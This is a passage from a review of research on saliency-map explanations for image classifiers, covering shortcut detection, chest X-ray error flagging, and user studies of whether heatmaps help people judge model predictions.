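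When a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, the developer therefore has reason to run the editing test, but not yet to reject the model. These four methods did not include Grad-CAM, whose coarser maps may produce more or fewer false alarms.

### Why unknown shortcuts are harder to find

Confirming a known shortcut is fairly simple. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and mapping the class associated with it. For the hand X-rays, this means choosing tagged images and mapping the "pre-puberty" class. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may do neither. If the tag appears in 2% of the images, a random sample of 50 will contain no tagged images 36% of the time, and maps of untagged images can't highlight the tag.

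The developer also has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant, which is easiest when it is a compact object such as a tag. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of images in one class, none of the methods reliably showed that the model relied on the blur. Even a map that highlights the whole background cannot show whether the model is responding to the blur or to something in the scene.

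The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanations and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected the model, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which tests how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

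Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disagree with part of this. They show that the similarity measures from the 2022 study can give almost the same score to perfect heatmaps and pure noise (0.991 and 0.996 in one test). They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from a single heatmap whether it came from a model with a shortcut.

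For each of three planted features, researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes, then tested whether a classifier could tell faulty models from clean ones by their heatmaps. On models it had not seen before, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% by chance. It often succeeded even on pictures without the planted feature, so heatmaps can contain signs of a shortcut that people tend to miss. But the classifier had learned from models with the same planted feature, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have that information.

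An explanation may be easier to act on if it shows what a feature looks like as well as where it is. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces a picture of the typical evidence for each disease. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was readable in the picture for that disease. It also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, although they had not added it to that class. Retraining the model with guidance made it depend less on the text.

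*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses synthetic X-rays to look for features, such as catheters, that accompany a diagnosis. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays for the same features.

### Heatmaps as a warning of individual errors

Finding a shortcut requires looking for a pattern across many images. A hospital might also want to use a single patient's map to tell whether that prediction is wrong. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* suggested in 2019 that a prediction could be ignored when its map clearly highlights an irrelevant region.

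Research on chest X-rays had already given reasons for doubt. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published CheXlocalize, a benchmark of X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists had outlined each finding. Measured against those outlines, saliency maps located the findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. But maps that miss the exact spot can still warn of errors if they are less accurate for wrong predictions than for right ones.

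In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this directly. They trained a CNN (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from NIH, and tested both on 25,554 other images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one image showed one of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

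Across 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the CNN and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline for 88.8%. The result depended heavily on the finding. The CNN's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of pleural thickenings in Hanoi.

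*HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia study from July 2026, reported much better agreement. Grad-CAM's heatmaps covered more than 70% of the annotated area in 92.7% of 300 randomly selected X-rays. However, covering a large area of infection is easier than locating a small nodule, and the figure does not show whether the maps were worse when the model was wrong.

To compare correct and wrong decisions, Chapagai and colleagues calculated the *enrichment* of each map, which is the share of the heat that fell on the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupied. If the chest takes up 60% of a picture and gets 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5, while evenly spread heat gives 1. For the CNN, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings.

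The table shows how well two signals separated correct reported findings from wrong ones, again as an AUC where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and its threshold for reporting a finding. The last two columns show the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector Chapagai and colleagues had fitted at NIH. This detector already used confidence and the agreement between the model's outputs for an image and its mirror image.

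| Site | CNN: confidence alone | CNN: enrichment alone | CNN: change from adding enrichment | Transformer: change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 | +0.0002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 | +0.0048 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 | +0.0017 |

The models' confidence predicted errors only modestly well, and adding the maps barely improved the prediction. Allowing for sampling error, the gain was at most 0.011 for either model at any site. The CNN's structure helps explain why. Its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of a rearranged class score, so a confident false alarm needs strong evidence somewhere in the image. That evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding.

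Enrichment made the CNN's error detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, findings with more heat on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for the other signals, so the detector learned to treat such heat as a warning. In Hanoi, findings with more heat on the chest were more likely to be correct. The relation changed in the same direction for two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM.

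The relation at NIH was weak, and enrichment alone was close to chance there, so "reversal" may overstate the change. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change came from the mix of findings at each hospital, because enrichment was also near chance in Hanoi when they examined each finding separately. The labels may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports, so some findings counted as wrong were probably real, while five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels. Whatever the cause, a hospital cannot know the relation without labelled cases of its own.

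Refitting the detector with local labels still did not help it catch false alarms, but it improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. Enrichment is also a crude summary, since a map can score as high for highlighting the wrong lung as for highlighting the correct one. The study therefore rules out a simple automatic check of whether the heat lies on the chest, but a more detailed comparison might do better.

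Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to adjust the thresholds. At Stanford, the CNN detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at NIH, because the threshold from NIH was too high. It still ranked such images well, with an AUC of 0.83.

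## What people learn from looking at the maps

An automatic measure of how much heat fell on the chest barely helped to detect a model's errors on X-rays. People might find a map more useful, since they can recognise what it highlights. Researchers have tested this by showing people maps and measuring what they can do with them.

### The original Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers. The first used photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories. For each of 90 photograph-category pairs, workers saw a map for that category and said which of the two it depicted. The 43 workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation was no help and Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly.

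This task measures how well a map picks out one object, not whether the network's answer is right or what that answer depends on. Researchers still use similar tasks. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from a heatmap and a masked copy of the picture, then chose the clearest of several explanations. A map can do well on both tasks by highlighting the most recognisable part of an object, even if the network used something else.

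In the other experiment, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers favoured the more accurate network with both methods.

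Both networks were always right, so workers never had to spot an error. The result for guided backpropagation is also a reason for caution, because its maps hardly change when a network's weights are random. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 partly because its maps looked tidier.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) made a similar comparison of AlexNet, VGG-16 and the more accurate ResNet-50, but got a different result. Students who saw heatmaps, including Grad-CAM's, were no better at rating the networks' reliability than students who saw no explanation.

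### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict when it will be right. Akula and Zhu tested whether explanations helped 180 psychology students do this for a network that identified bird species. One group saw only images and predictions, five groups also saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation. The heatmaps came from CAM, Grad-CAM and three other methods, not from a transformer's attention weights, although the paper's title refers to attention.

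The students then judged which images the network would classify correctly. None of the heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Students did better with the concept-based method TCAV and with counterfactual explanations, which show how the picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at 1.7 and TCAV's at 7.4. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from heatmaps.

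Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from showing people saliency maps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a CNN would detect the cat or horse in a new photograph. Everyone first saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half also saw saliency maps for these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not Grad-CAM. Participants were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without (p = 0.045).

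The network's errors remained hard to predict. Overall, participants' predictions were 79.4% accurate when the network had found the animal, 46.9% when it had reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it had missed the animal. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 test photographs.

The maps also changed what people thought the network used. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of the features participants listed with maps and 54.6% of those listed without maps. People who saw maps mentioned background and colour less often. A network may well depend on brightness or contrast, but a heatmap can't show this because such properties don't belong to any one place in the picture.

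### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People often want to know whether to believe a particular prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments, each with 50 online participants, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. When the pictures were of birds, the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On everyday ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

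In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct species. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% when it had not, compared with 25% by chance. When asked instead which species the network had predicted, they were right 69.2% of the time for correctly classified birds and 53.6% for the others. The maps therefore gave them some idea of what the network had predicted, which helps identify the correct species only when the prediction is right.

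On ImageNet photographs, telling people the object's name made them slightly worse at choosing the right map. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who knew the name favoured maps that covered the object neatly.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most groups also saw an explanation, and the study compared people who saw maps with people who didn't.

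| Explanation shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images with the same label | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small region that keeps the class score high. People did about as well with Grad-CAM as with a map of the most eye-catching object, which a separate program made without using the classifier. On ImageNet, similar training images were significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. When a network labels a bee-eater a "lorikeet", for example, pictures of lorikeets make the mistake easy to see. Showing similar training images did harm when the task was to identify closely related dog breeds, possibly because most people can't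 tell them apart.

The image set was unusually hard, since the network's label was wrong on about two thirds of the images, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted to reflect how often the network is right in practice, people reached 84.79% accuracy with confidence scores alone and up to 88.77% with heatmaps. Some of that gain may come from greater trust, because people with Grad-CAM maps tended to accept more labels and most labels in this setting were right.

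Machine-learning researchers also did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 of them. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 76.67% of the time. The sample is very small, and there was no group without explanations.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In medical studies, AI predictions have improved clinicians' accuracy, but explanations have added little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5%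 alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

These studies do not show whether maps can protect clinicians from a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

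Each participant judged two cases without AI, then three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half of them also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| AI support | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
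| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would be much smaller than the 11.3-point drop the biased model caused.

The explanations contained clues to the problem. They highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians may not have recognised that this evidence was irrelevant, because heat over a bone does not show that the model is responding to the bone's density.

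### Why readers draw the wrong conclusion

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments and interview studies on saliency maps for images. Müller emphasises that a map shows where a model finds its evidence but not what it does with that evidence. This fits the results of *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Maps did not improve their guesses, probably because people already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

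Readers tend to fill in the missing reason themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how someone who sees heat on an object may conclude that the network uses the object as a person would. The map seems to confirm what the reader expected even if the network relies on different features.

A map that looks reasonable can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In one, people with maps became more likely to accept the model's low-confidence predictions and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones. In another, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

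The same thing can happen with text. In a study by Lai and Tan, cited by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people trying to detect fake reviews trusted the model's predictions more when words were highlighted, even when the words were random.

Careful readers have the same difficulty when maps for right and wrong answers look alike, as the CNN's did in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the CNN's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heat was most concentrated on the chest lowered it to 50.3%.

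### When maps have helped

Maps do help in some tasks. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages overlap because many studies reported several outcomes. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies in the review reported statistical tests. Eshghi and colleagues note that studies often measure human trust in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

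Maps helped people most consistently with finding biases and bugs. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which people had to predict a model's answers. Maps helped when the model relied on a bias, and when it told two similar kinds of leaf apart by details that people could learn to look for. They did not help people understand why a model kept confusing two similar species of fox. The maps for correct and incorrect predictions probably looked almost identical, so people needed to know more than where the model was looking.

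Maps can also be useful for teaching. In two studies, learners practised telling similar categories apart with saliency maps as feedback, and then did better on a later test. In both studies, the model was right and the learners did not know where to look. Müller found more generally that maps helped people classify images only when the model's answer was correct, which would follow if maps mainly encourage people to agree with the model. When people had to judge the model itself, maps were usually more helpful if the model was wrong.

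Researchers can disagree about what counts as a benefit. In one study, maps made people less likely to recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues considered the maps of limited value because people still didn't fully reject the classifier, while Müller counts the same study as evidence that maps help people find biases.

Professional developers told interviewers that they use saliency maps to form and test hypotheses about what a model relies on, and to find weaknesses even when its predictions are correct. But after finding one apparent problem in a few examples, some developers stopped looking for others, and they did not always know how to fix what they had found.

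Only about 6% of the studies in Müller's review involved AI experts. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Their tasks did not include finding a fault in the model, although earlier research had found the most consistent benefits for that task.
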